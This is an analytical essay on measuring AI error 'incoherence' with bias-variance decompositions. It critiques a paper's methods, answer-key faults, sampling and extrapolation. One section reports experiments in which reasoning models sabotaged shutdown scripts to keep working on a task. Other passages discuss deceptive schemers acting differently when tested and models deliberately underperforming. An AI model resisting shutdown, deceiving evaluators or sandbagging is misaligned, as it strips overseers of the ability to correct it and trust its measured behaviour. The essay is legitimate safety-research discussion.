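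The transformers had between 47 thousand and 5 million parameters. Each one started from 4,096 different points and followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps. The variance share rose during the run for every model size. The smaller models eventually lost the correct path and stalled, which kept their variance share lower. Larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, so Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

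However, this variance isn't the scatter between repeated samples. The transformers always chose the most probable digit, so the same starting point should lead to the same path every time. The variance comes from comparing different starting points. If $e_j$ is the gap between the minimum and the final position of run $j$, and $\bar{e}$ is the average gap, then

$$\text{bias} = \|\bar{e}\|_A^2, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \|e_j - \bar{e}\|_A^2,$$

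where $n$ is the number of starting points and $\|\cdot\|_A$ is a distance that gives more weight to steep directions.

For example, suppose that in one dimension a model always stops 0.1 short of the minimum, whichever side it starts from, and half its runs start on each side. The final gaps are −0.1 and 0.1, which average to zero. The bias is therefore 0 and the variance share is 1, even though the model makes the same kind of mistake every time and would repeat each run exactly.

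The fixed step length could also raise variance's share of the error. A program that can only take steps of 0.005 can't settle at the minimum, so unless it has a stopping rule, it keeps jumping around it. A transformer that imitated the program perfectly would do the same. If its final points fell on different sides of the minimum, their distances from it would mostly cancel in the average, and nearly all of the small remaining error would count as variance. Part of the rise in variance's share with model size could then reflect better imitation. The size of this effect depends on how large the transformers' errors were compared with a single step.

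A commenter on *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* defended the experiment as evidence that models learn the right target before they become good optimisers. The faster fall in bias shows that larger models' final positions are centred more accurately on the minimum, but not that their failures vary from one attempt to the next, which is what the variance share measures in the exam and coding experiments.

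### What the authors changed

Replying to *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, one of the hot mess paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The author suggested calling the measure "cross-sample error-consistency" and distinguished it from how few errors a model makes and from whether the errors within a single transcript resemble one another, neither of which the team had studied.

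Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, which the team had written more hastily than the paper, but maintained that the criticism of the paper was mistaken. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues call the effect of long tasks their most robust finding and describe the relation between intelligence and error incoherence as "inconsistent". They also changed the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent" and added a point about the limits of measuring open-ended goals.

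The paper changed less. Hägele and colleagues replaced "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" in much of the abstract but kept the sentence about larger models being more incoherent in several settings. They still conclude that advanced systems will probably fail in ways that "do not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal". The new name describes the measurement better, but that conclusion goes well beyond what they measured.

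### Extrapolating to more capable models

The research dates from the summer of 2025, and Sohl-Dickstein relies on scaling laws to extend its trends to much more capable models. Suppose that bias and variance each follow such a law as model size $N$ grows:

$$B = aN^{-\alpha}, \qquad V = bN^{-\beta}, \qquad \text{variance share} = \frac{V}{B+V} = \frac{1}{1 + (a/b)\,N^{\beta-\alpha}}.$$

The share approaches 1 if bias falls faster than variance ($\alpha > \beta$) and 0 if variance falls faster. A small error in either exponent can therefore reverse the long-run forecast.

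Suppose, for example, that bias and variance are equal in today's models and $\alpha$ is 0.30. A model a thousand times larger then has a share of 0.59 if $\beta$ is 0.25, or 0.41 if $\beta$ is 0.35. Even in the first case, the share would not reach 0.9 until models were about $10^{19}$ times larger. The noisy trend on the hardest exam questions is weak support for such a forecast.

Hard questions also become easier as models improve. The share fell with size on questions that were easy for Qwen3, so a rise on today's hard questions could later turn into a fall. Sohl-Dickstein answers that more capable models will take on longer tasks, and that length is the more reliable predictor. The similar curves across Qwen3 sizes partly support this. But the argument only works if a long task remains difficult for the models that attempt it, and a task that takes hundreds of actions today may be routine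 for a later system.

Results from newer models are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In Mustahsan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 had a higher share than GPT-4o but was also far more accurate, so we can't separate a trend in how models fail from the effect of higher accuracy.

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its current state determines what can happen next. Systems that optimise a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, so a system picked at random would almost certainly not be an optimiser.

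*Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* answers that systems able to write grammatical English or do arithmetic are just as rare in this sense. Developers don't pick systems at random, and training pushes models strongly towards useful behaviour. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, and said the point was that almost every desirable property takes work to produce. On this reading, rarity applies equally to pursuing the right goal and to pursuing any goal effectively, so we can't use it to predict which one training will achieve first.

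The other theoretical argument is that variance accumulates over a series of actions unless something corrects it. But consistent errors accumulate too. Suppose each step adds an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$ and a constant drift $\delta$ in one direction. After $n$ steps, the variance is $n\sigma^2$ and the bias is $(n\delta)^2$, so

$$\text{variance share} = \frac{n\sigma^2}{n\sigma^2 + n^2\delta^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + n\delta^2}.$$

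With $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the share falls from 0.91 after 10 steps to 0.09 after 1,000. Accumulation alone therefore doesn't explain why the share rises with length, but corrections that remove steady drift more effectively than random error could.

The forecast also depends on whether developers train for the right objective. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into a model's average departure from its training objective and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. They expect the first part and the variance to approach zero as models become more capable, but greater capability doesn't close the gap. They believe their own tasks had no meaningful gap of this kind. Where there is one, they worry that it would come to dominate the error, so variance's share of the error would fall towards zero.

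## The choice of target, and what consistent failure shows

Variance depends only on a model's samples, but bias also depends on the target we choose to compare them with. Tests usually come with an answer key, but the target could also be the outcome that the training objective rewards, what the developer intended, or what the user asked for. These four often coincide. When they differ, the choice of target can determine whether the same samples look consistently wrong or merely erratic.

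Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article in about 100 words, and three samples have 120, 140 and 160 words. The developer intended the model to follow such requests without omitting anything important, which takes 110 words for this article. But the people who rated answers during training preferred longer summaries, so the training objective rewards 150 words most. A benchmark has a reference summary of 135 words. The samples have a mean length of 140 words and a variance of 267, whichever of these four lengths we use as the target.

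| Target | Words | Bias | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 135 | 25 | 0.91 |
| Training objective | 150 | 100 | 0.73 |
| Developer's intention | 110 | 900 | 0.23 |
| User's request | 100 | 1,600 | 0.14 |

Measured against the answer key, more than 90% of the error is scatter. Measured against the user's request, most of it is consistent wordiness.

### Wrong answer keys

The fourth premise in the argument about goals is that failures on tests with known answers resemble the failures that matter for safety. This presupposes that the answers are known. Hägele and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that their tests contain no wrong labels.

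Gema, one of that team, had earlier led a check of the labels in MMLU, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024). Fourteen experts re-examined 100 questions from each of the exam's 57 subjects. Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. In virology, the worst subject, 57% of the questions checked were faulty, and about a third had the wrong answer in the key. Ten leading models scored between 0.55 and 0.60 on the full virology sample, but between 0.86 and 0.93 on the questions without errors.

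A faulty answer key can affect the decomposition in different ways. If the key is wrong, a model that reliably gives the true answer has a large bias and almost no variance. If a question has two right answers and the key lists only one, a model that alternates between them is always right but is marked wrong half the time. Under pass-or-fail scoring, half of that recorded error is variance.

Wrong answer keys distort the variance share more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong, and a model always fails those questions but has the same pass rate on all the others. If that pass rate rises from 0.6 to 0.95, the variance share on the correctly keyed questions rises by the same amount, from 0.6 to 0.95. But the share over the whole test falls from 0.53 to 0.46, because the wrongly keyed questions now cause about half of the recorded error. Wrong keys of this kind therefore can't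 explain why the share rose with model size on the hardest questions, and may have hidden part of the rise. Questions with several right answers could have the opposite effect, especially if models reason longest about them.

A model can also give the answer in the key when the key is wrong. In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suspect that these models had memorised the questions with their official answers.

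Other benchmarks have faults too. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) covers nine widely used benchmarks and describes another kind of fault, in which grading software rejects a right answer because of its format. A model that always uses that format would fail every time. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) finds that the makers of newer benchmarks copied some wrong labels from older ones.

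Consistent failure can help find such faults, but it's a weak sign of one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models on statistics exams, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly and found two wrong answer keys, both in a high school exam. The other questions were hard, relied on images, or referred to earlier questions that the models couldn't see. *The Shared Word* (2026), which uses a test built from Dutch word puzzles, checked 532 answers that had been marked wrong and had each appeared at least six times, and found that only three should have counted as correct.

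### Tests that reject working code

Software tests can be faulty in the same way as an exam key, though they seem more objective. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole benchmark.

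In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task is to change a program that draws diagrams of code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A correct solution that uses a different function name fails because the test file can't load.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, the engineers who originally repaired one mathematical function fixed three problems. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often made the requested repair correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. Such a run has no error when measured against the user's request, but it adds to the bias measured against the tests if the model does the same thing every time.

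OpenAI selected tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the benchmark as a whole. But the tasks a model fails repeatedly produce most of its bias. Hägele and colleagues used the same benchmark, so some of the bias they measured probably comes from the tests.

Success can be misleading too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled it in its written reasoning from a later version of the software.

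### Who decides which answer is aligned?

In the safety questionnaires that Hägele and colleagues used, the target is the option that somebody labelled as aligned. That label is a judgement, not a right answer of the kind a chemistry question has.

Suppose a questionnaire asks whether a model would accept a change to its training objective, and the model refuses in 27 of 30 samples because the question doesn't explain who wants the change or why. If the answer key marks acceptance as correct, the pass rate and the variance share under pass-or-fail scoring are both 0.1. A reader who considers refusal the better answer would calculate a variance share of 0.9 from the same samples.

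If the model had split evenly between the two options, the share would be 0.5 under either label. Hägele and colleagues give a similar example, chosen for its unusually high variance, in which Sonnet 4 switches between two options in almost every sample when asked about being disconnected. A disputed label therefore matters most when the answers are consistent enough to suggest a goal.

Even an undisputed label applies only to what a model writes about itself, not to what the model does when somebody tries to shut it down.

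### Shutdown resistance

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) tested this by giving reasoning models a series of problems and telling them to allow a shutdown. According to Graham and colleagues, the models often sabotaged the shutdown script so that they could keep working. The sabotage could be a sign of self-preservation, but the models also had an unfinished task, which could explain it too.

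Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined a similar set-up in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve maths problems, which it had to request one at a time. The third problem came with a notice that requesting the next one would shut down the machine. They counted a run as compliant only if the model made that request immediately. In non-compliant runs, it might try to submit its answers early, save its work or inspect the shutdown script.

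The table gives the results of 1,000 runs under each instruction. The shares are calculated from the rates in those runs under pass-or-fail scoring, once with immediate compliance as the target and once with its opposite, protecting the task.

| Instruction about shutdown | Immediate compliance | Share if the target is compliance | Share if the target is protecting the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in advance | 7% | 0.07 | 0.93 |
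| Comply with any shutdown notice | 84% | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Compliance comes before every other instruction | 100% | undefined (no errors) | 0 |

In the first row, we could describe the model either as consistently resisting shutdown or as doing its assigned task with occasional lapses. Its instructions don't determine which description is fair.

Compliance stayed at 100% when the researchers added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. It was also 100% under the original instructions if the shutdown came after the model had submitted its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the clarified instructions. The researchers conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive, though they don't rule out a mild preference for survival. Palisade Research, which ran the original experiment, had written its own clarified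 prompts, but these were less effective, even when Google DeepMind tried them in its version of the experiment.

One of two objections critics raised in the discussion below the post was that an instruction to comply with any shutdown notice isn't very ambiguous. They argued that a student who has agreed to hand over a pen during a quiz wouldn't normally hide it. One of the researchers replied that an escape room is a better comparison, because the model often suspected that the notice was part of the puzzle. Gemini raised this possibility in 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance instruction and in 89% of those with one, which were fewer.

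The other objection was that the model did reason its way to the dangerous conclusion that it can't finish a task if somebody turns it off. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. On this view, a clear instruction outweighed the reasoning in this case but didn't remove it, and developers can't anticipate every case. Nanda answered that a model that adopts the goal it is given and obeys limits on it is much safer than one with its own goal that persists across tasks.

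Both sides can accept the same compliance rates. They disagree about what the model would do in other situations, and neither side can determine that from the bias or variance in these runs.

### Two sources of bias that don't add up

Hägele and colleagues' forecast for badly chosen objectives relies on splitting bias into a learning gap and a flaw in the objective itself. Write $m$ for the central prediction, $o$ for the outcome that the objective rewards most and $y$ for the intended outcome. Then

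$$m - y = (m - o) + (o - y).$$

This is correct, but the error contains the square of $m - y$, which is

$$(m-y)^2 = (m-o)^2 + (o-y)^2 + 2(m-o)(o-y).$$

In the summary example, the mean is 140 words, the objective favours 150 and the developer intended 110. The gaps are −10 and 40, and their squares add up to 1,700. The squared bias is only 900, because the last term, twice the product of the gaps, is −800. The model hadn't fully learned the raters' taste for long summaries, which partly offset the flaw in the objective.

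If further training moves the mean to 150, the model matches its objective perfectly, but the bias measured against the developer's intention rises from 900 to 1,600. At a mean of 160, the cross term is +800 and this bias is 2,500.

The cross term is zero only if one of the gaps is zero or, for outcomes with several dimensions, if the gaps are at right angles. Log loss doesn't avoid the problem. For any Bregman divergence, the three-way comparison leaves a similar term:

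$$D_F(y \,\|\, m) = D_F(y \,\|\, o) + D_F(o \,\|\, m) + \big(F'(o) - F'(m)\big)(y - o).$$

So in general, we need an arbitrary rule for dividing the cross term before we can say what percentage of the error comes from a badly chosen objective. Hägele and colleagues' long-run prediction still holds after this correction. As $m$ approaches $o$, the cross term and the learning gap both shrink to zero, leaving only the flaw in the objective. Before that point, though, bias can rise while the model gets better at what its developers trained it to do.

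If $k$ is the answer in the key, the measured distance is $m - k$. When the key is faulty, this distance also includes the difference between $k$ and the answer the developers intended.

### Many causes of the same wrong answer

Suppose the key correctly lists A this time, and a model answers B in 27 of 30 samples. The bias is the same whether the model has no idea and falls back on B, has learned a common misconception, prefers the second option whatever the question is, or knows that A is right and chooses B to appear less capable.

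Ignorance can count as either bias or variance, depending on how the model expresses it. If a model has no information about a four-option question and picks a letter at random, variance makes up about 93% of its error under log loss. If it gives each option a probability of 25% every time, its answers never vary, so all of its error is bias. Hägele and colleagues asked for probabilities from the commercial models to let the models express uncertainty. A model that responded with equal probabilities every time would have a variance share of 0, the same as one that always pursues a wrong goal.

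Comparing models can help distinguish misconceptions from hidden goals. Hägele and colleagues cite research that found larger models tend to make more of the same errors, even when different companies built them. Shared training material seems a more likely explanation than a shared hidden goal.

### Ability and propensity

*Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* makes a related objection to the synthetic optimiser experiment. The smallest transformers consistently missed the minimum because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were disposed to go elsewhere. The critic distinguishes this bias, which comes from a lack of ability, from bias due to a lack of propensity, which is what misalignment usually means. Since the experiment shows only the first kind, the critic concludes that it provides almost no evidence about misaligned superintelligence.

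David Johnston, a commenter, defended the link between consistent failure and wrong goals. A common worry is that as AI systems improve, their competence will carry over to new situations better than their good intentions. Such a system would competently pursue the wrong goal, so its failures should be consistent. Johnston mentioned a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. If competence doesn't carry over better than good intentions, failures in new situations will mostly be mistakes, and there is less reason to expect mistakes to repeat. High variance with low bias is therefore some evidence against the worrying scenario. Johnston called this evidence "extremely weak" but thought it should count.

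The critic replied that bias and variance will probably both fall as models improve, and that either could fall faster in a world with deceptive schemers, because a schemer would look friendly during the measurements.

Johnston is right that a pattern can be evidence without being proof, but it is evidence against a wrong goal only if such a goal would have produced a different pattern on the same test. The coin game meets this condition because running to the right and collecting the coin lead to different places. A graduate physics question mostly doesn't, since a model with a hidden aim usually has no reason to get it wrong and may have good reason to answer correctly.

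The trend with model size has the same weakness. Bias on exam questions fell as models grew, as we'd expect if most of it came from inability. Extending that curve to larger models predicts how quickly their remaining ignorance will shrink, not how often they will pursue goals their developers don't share.

### Why behaviour alone doesn't determine a goal

More data on a system's behaviour wouldn't be enough to settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for the problem of inferring what people want from their behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy $\pi$, a complete list of what the person does in each situation. An observer who knows $\pi$ perfectly looks for pairs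 $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. The ambiguity can also arise with planners that use the reward. For example, a chess player who loses every game may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well.

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Three degenerate explanations are then about as simple as any that fit:

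- The person wants nothing and just follows $\pi$.
- The person is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what $\pi$ prescribes.
- The person always picks the worst available action, and hates doing what $\pi$ prescribes.

Worse, every planner $p$ has a counterpart $-p$ that treats each reward function as its negative. Combining $-p$ with $-R$ produces the same behaviour as combining $p$ with the reward function $R$, and takes a program of about the same length. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite. These results assume a programming language that can express basic operations such as negation briefly. The further claim that sensible explanations are more complex than the degenerate ones rests on informal arguments.

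To infer a goal, an observer has to make what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about what counts as roughly rational and which goals are likely. A popular one is that people are "noisily rational", choosing each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Under this assumption, a model that answers B in 90% of samples and A in 10% would value B more than A by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, and the occasional A would be noise.

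Treating bias as the sign of a wrong goal and variance as a failure to pursue any goal comes close to making the same assumption. That assumption works badly for people because many of their mistakes are systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, though presumably none of them had the goal of matching prices to those digits.

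Goals can still be inferred despite the theorem. People routinely judge each other's aims and often agree, because they share many assumptions. For a language model, researchers can also use its training history and written reasoning, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda did with Gemini. But a variance share includes none of this additional evidence.

### How far test failures generalise

Premise 4 is plausible for ordinary mistakes. If a coding agent's failures on well-designed tests are mostly inconsistent, its failures on similar jobs at work may be too. The premise is much weaker for misaligned goals, because the tests with the least disputed targets mainly measure ability. The minimum of a mathematical function is beyond dispute, but failing to find it is not evidence about a model's motives. When a model avoids shutdown, that might reveal something about its motives, but researchers still disagree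 about whether it was disobeying or following its instructions.

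## Whether repeated samples are independent draws from one distribution

Thirty answers to a question are useful mainly for estimating what would happen in runs that nobody has recorded. Statisticians usually make such estimates from samples that are independent and identically distributed. Samples are independent if knowing one doesn't help to predict another, and identically distributed if each outcome has the same probability in every sample. Rolls of a single die meet both conditions, even if the die is loaded.

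The squared-error identity holds for any fixed distribution, whether or not the samples are independent. It also holds exactly for a list of 30 recorded numbers, as long as we take the mean and the averages over that list. Squared bias and variance would add up to the mean squared error even if somebody had copied one answer 30 times, so the fact that they add up doesn't show that the samples were drawn independently from one distribution.

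If the samples are not independent, 30 of them may carry no more information than ten independent ones, and the chance that a retry succeeds may differ from the variance share. The samples must also come from the same distribution as the runs we want to draw conclusions about, with the same prompts, settings and circumstances.

### Thirty samples in ten clusters

In Hägele and colleagues' exam experiments, the 30 samples per question came from ten random sets of worked examples, with three runs for each set. The samples are therefore clustered by set, because a set that steers the model towards answer B is likely to produce B in all three of its runs.

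The law of total variance separates the effect of the context $C$ from the noise that remains at a fixed prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid C)]}_{\text{sampling noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[X \mid C])}_{\text{context effects}}.$$

Suppose A is correct, and a model always answers A with five of the contexts and always answers B with the other five. Under pass-or-fail scoring, the pass rate is 0.5, the bias and the variance are both 0.25, and the variance share is 0.5. But all of this variance comes from the contexts, because the model always gives the same answer to a fixed prompt. A user whose prompt leads to B will get B on every retry.

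A model that tossed a coin at every prompt would have the same pass rate, bias and variance share, but all of its variance would be sampling noise, and half of all retries would succeed.

Hägele and colleagues state that their variance includes randomness from both resampling and changes of context. Including both makes sense for predicting performance across many prompts, but it is less suitable for judging whether a model behaves erratically, because a model can respond to irrelevant examples in a regular way. Hägele and colleagues also counted the GPQA questions on which resampling, a change of context or both produced at least one different answer. One stray answer counts as much as an even split, so the count can't show how much of the variance each source contributes.

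The data would allow that calculation. *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (Gruber and Buettner, 2023) estimates the variance between clusters as the average similarity within clusters minus the average similarity between them. For letters, similarity can be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they differ. In the example with five contexts for each answer, runs with the same context always match, and runs with different contexts match four times out of nine. The estimated context part of the Brier variance is therefore $1 - 4/9 \approx 0.56$. For the coin-tossing model, the estimate would be zero on average.

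This estimator converges on the true value only as the number of clusters, here the contexts, grows. Running each context 300 times instead of three would not make up for having just ten contexts. If the context completely determines the answer, the 30 samples from running ten contexts three times each carry only as much information as ten samples.

Clustering also limits what averaging can do. If any two samples have covariance $\mathrm{Cov}$, the average of $n$ samples has variance

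$$\frac{1}{n}\mathrm{Var} + \frac{n-1}{n}\mathrm{Cov}.$$

Gruber and Buettner give the example of averaging versions of a generative model from successive rounds of training. The variance was about 0.0052 and the covariance between versions 0.0049, so averaging any number of versions could reduce the variance by at most 0.0003. For several samples that share a prompt, the covariance is the part of the variance that comes from the context. Averaging o4-mini's answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but a user who keeps repeating one prompt may see a smaller reduction. The formula with the covariance term applies to squared error and the Brier score. According to *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, most other proper scores have no covariance term.

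The contexts varied for GPQA but not for the safety questions or the SWE-bench tasks, so the share of error due to variance on GPQA includes prompt effects that the share on SWE-bench leaves out.

### Temperature and the distribution of answers

Even at a fixed prompt, the distribution depends on how the software picks tokens. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain that the software divides each token's raw score by the temperature $T$ before it converts the scores into probabilities. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

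$$p_T(i) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

The formula breaks down at $T = 0$, where the software takes the most likely token instead. If a model chooses between A and B with a single token, the temperature changes its variance share under pass-or-fail scoring as follows:

| Temperature | Probability of A | Probability of B | Share if A is right | Share if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
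| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | undefined (no errors) | 0 |

Other settings can remove answers. For Qwen3, Hägele and colleagues used the recommended temperature of 0.6 and a "top-p" of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a probability of 95%. In a choice between two tokens, an option with a probability of 14% at temperature 1 falls below 5% at temperature 0.6. Top-p then discards it, so it never appears, however many samples are drawn.

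*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores less noisy. In one of its examples, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, chances above one half become 1 and the rest become 0. Average accuracy stays at 50%, but variance's share of the error falls from one third to 0. Wang found a similar shift when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At temperature 0.8, most of the noise came from variation among repeated answers to the same question, while at 0.2 most came from differences between questions. The total noise was about the same.

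Reasoning models complicate this because temperature also affects the text they generate before the answer. Suppose a model reaches the right answer only if it picks the better of two tokens at two points in its reasoning, and at temperature 1 it does so with a probability of 0.6 at each point. All other runs end in the same wrong answer. The model is then right in 36% of runs at temperature 1, in 44% at temperature 0.6 and in every run at temperature 0. Its most common answer at temperature 1 is wrong, so a run at temperature 0 doesn't necessarily give the central prediction of the runs at higher temperatures.

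### What the server adds

Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation that remains at temperature 0 mainly to server load. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured such effects in token probabilities across several kinds of processor. The effects were negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Above temperature 0, small changes in the distribution between samples matter little for the variance share. If server load moves the probability of a right answer back and forth between 0.58 and 0.62, that accounts for only 0.0004 of a total variance of 0.24. At temperature 0, numerical effects and changes in the environment are the only sources of variation left, yet in Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, whole-benchmark scores varied at least as much from run to run at temperature 0 as at the recommended settings.

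Server conditions can also make samples less independent, since requests sent in the same minute share the same load. Requests sent months apart may reach different versions of a model.

Developers can remove the numerical variation, but this slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes server software that does this with an average slowdown of about 34%. Users can also give each request a seed, a number that determines the sequence of random draws. With both in place, two runs with the same prompt and seed produce identical outputs, even above temperature 0, so independent samples need different seeds. Hägele and colleagues used a different seed for each sample.

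### Estimating bias and variance from 30 samples

As Kohavi and Wolpert warned, a small set of samples makes variance look too low and bias too high. If we measure squared distances from the sample mean and divide by the number of samples $K$, the expected results for independent samples are

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V] = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Big)V, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat B] = B + \frac{V}{K}.$$

The estimated variance is too low by 1/30 of the true variance with 30 samples and by 1/15 with 15. A true variance share of 0.50 would therefore be estimated at about 0.48 and 0.47, respectively. When Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question, each half had about 15 samples, so this error can't explain the difference between the halves. Clustering is a bigger concern in that comparison because, if some contexts make a model reason longer, the two halves contain different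 mixtures of contexts. Clustering also increases the estimation error, to 1/10 of the variance if all the variance comes from differences between ten contexts.

Testing more questions doesn't remove the error, because the estimates for all questions err in the same direction. Wang tested this by estimating how much the gap between two models varies from question to question, using five samples per question from MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Without a correction, the typical error was still about 70% of the true value with 2,000 resampled questions.

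*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) shows how such a correction can affect conclusions. Potash asked seven models for probabilities and measured the gap between each direct answer and the value implied by the model's other answers. For some questions, Potash used three wordings and averaged the gaps. Pure noise rarely averages to exactly zero, so Potash subtracted a third of the noise variance from the squared average. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 on a log-odds scale, and similar noise. But the part that persisted across wordings was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, and GLM's value was too small to distinguish from zero. Each wording received one answer, so Potash's noise includes both the effect of the wording and the randomness of a single run.

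Unbiased estimators exist for both terms of the Brier score, although Hägele and colleagues write that they know of none for their log-loss and Brier measures. With independent samples, we can divide by $K-1$ instead of $K$ in the variance estimate, then subtract that estimate divided by $K$ from the bias estimate. If the samples are clustered and the answers are letters, the variance is the chance that two runs with different contexts disagree, and we can estimate it by the share of such pairs that do.

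The variance share is harder to estimate because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is usually biased. When both estimates are summed over hundreds of questions, though, the sums become stable and the remaining error is small.

The effect can be larger for log loss. If a model splits its letter answers evenly between two options, chance will usually put one of them ahead in the sample. The estimated variance is then too low by about 11% with 30 independent samples and 17% with 15. This underestimate nearly disappears when one answer has a clear lead. Because it is largest where answers are most scattered, it can't easily explain why variance makes up a larger share of the error on hard questions.

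A trend across questions also needs error bars, which depend on the number of questions as well as the number of answers. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers as if each came from a new question. Treating related questions as independent causes the same problem. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

Thirty independent samples also have a 74% chance of missing a response that occurs in 1% of runs. If none of the 30 shows a behaviour, its true rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at the 95% confidence level. If the behaviour depends entirely on the context, samples from ten contexts rule out only rates above 26%. Hägele and colleagues note that sampling a question more times tends to produce more rare answers.

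### Why agent runs are harder

The steps in an agent's run depend on one another. Hydari and Iqbal describe each round as a loop in which the model's output becomes an action, the action produces an observation, and the observation becomes part of the next round's input. A run with 200 actions is therefore still one sample of the outcome.

In an example from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 shared their first 93 tokens. One then continued with a plan to search for a particular piece of code, and the other with a plan to look through the source code more generally. The first run put its change in the wrong place and broke the program, while the second solved the task. The dependence of later steps on earlier ones within a run doesn't make separate runs depend on each other, but it does make outcomes vary and each sample take a lot of compute.

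*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports large differences between three runs of the same model on the same task. The differences were greatest on complex tasks involving several applications. On an expense task, the model Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs. *SaaS-Bench* takes this as a sign of deterministic failure, but three runs are weak evidence for that, because an agent that fails 80% of the time will fail all three about half the time.

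Saved memory and leftover files can make later runs depend on earlier ones. Suppose an agent has an even chance of choosing a good or a bad method on its first run, saves the method in its notes and follows the notes from then on. Thirty runs in a row will either all succeed or all fail. If they all fail, the variance share is 0. If somebody erases the notes before every run, the expected share is 0.5. The first result describes one agent's history, and the second describes what might happen across many new agents.

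Live databases and websites may also change between runs, and fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this. Hydari and Iqbal suggest using snapshots or replaying recorded tool results. This helps isolate the model's own variation, but a recording has no results for actions the agent didn't take when it was made.

### From tests to actual use

Test samples may be independent and still come from a different distribution than the runs in actual use. A company might put the same instructions before every customer's request, so part of the context would be the same across millions of runs. If those instructions have the same effect as one of the five contexts that always lead to B, a failure that produced a variance share of 0.5 in testing will occur in every one of those runs.

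Conversely, an agent's failures may be more scattered in deployment than in testing, because it may encounter more varied requests, documents and tool results.

A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, as critics expect of a deceptive schemer. More test samples would only make the estimate of its test behaviour more precise. Detecting the difference would require samples from actual use, where there is often no agreed target to calculate bias against.

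## Whether sampled text and actions have a central prediction

Even with thirty independent samples, we need a central prediction before we can split their error into bias and variance. For multiple-choice letters, we can use the most common answer, and for probabilities, an arithmetic or geometric mean. But thirty paragraphs, programs or sequences of actions have no obvious average. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis needs an "average" prediction as well as a way to measure distance from the truth.

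There are at least four candidates for the central prediction of text or code:

| Central prediction | How to find it | Is it unique? | Does the model ever produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean embedding | Turn each text into a list of numbers and average the lists | Yes, for a given embedding model | Usually not |
| Most typical sample | Pick the sample closest to all the others | Not if samples tie | Always |
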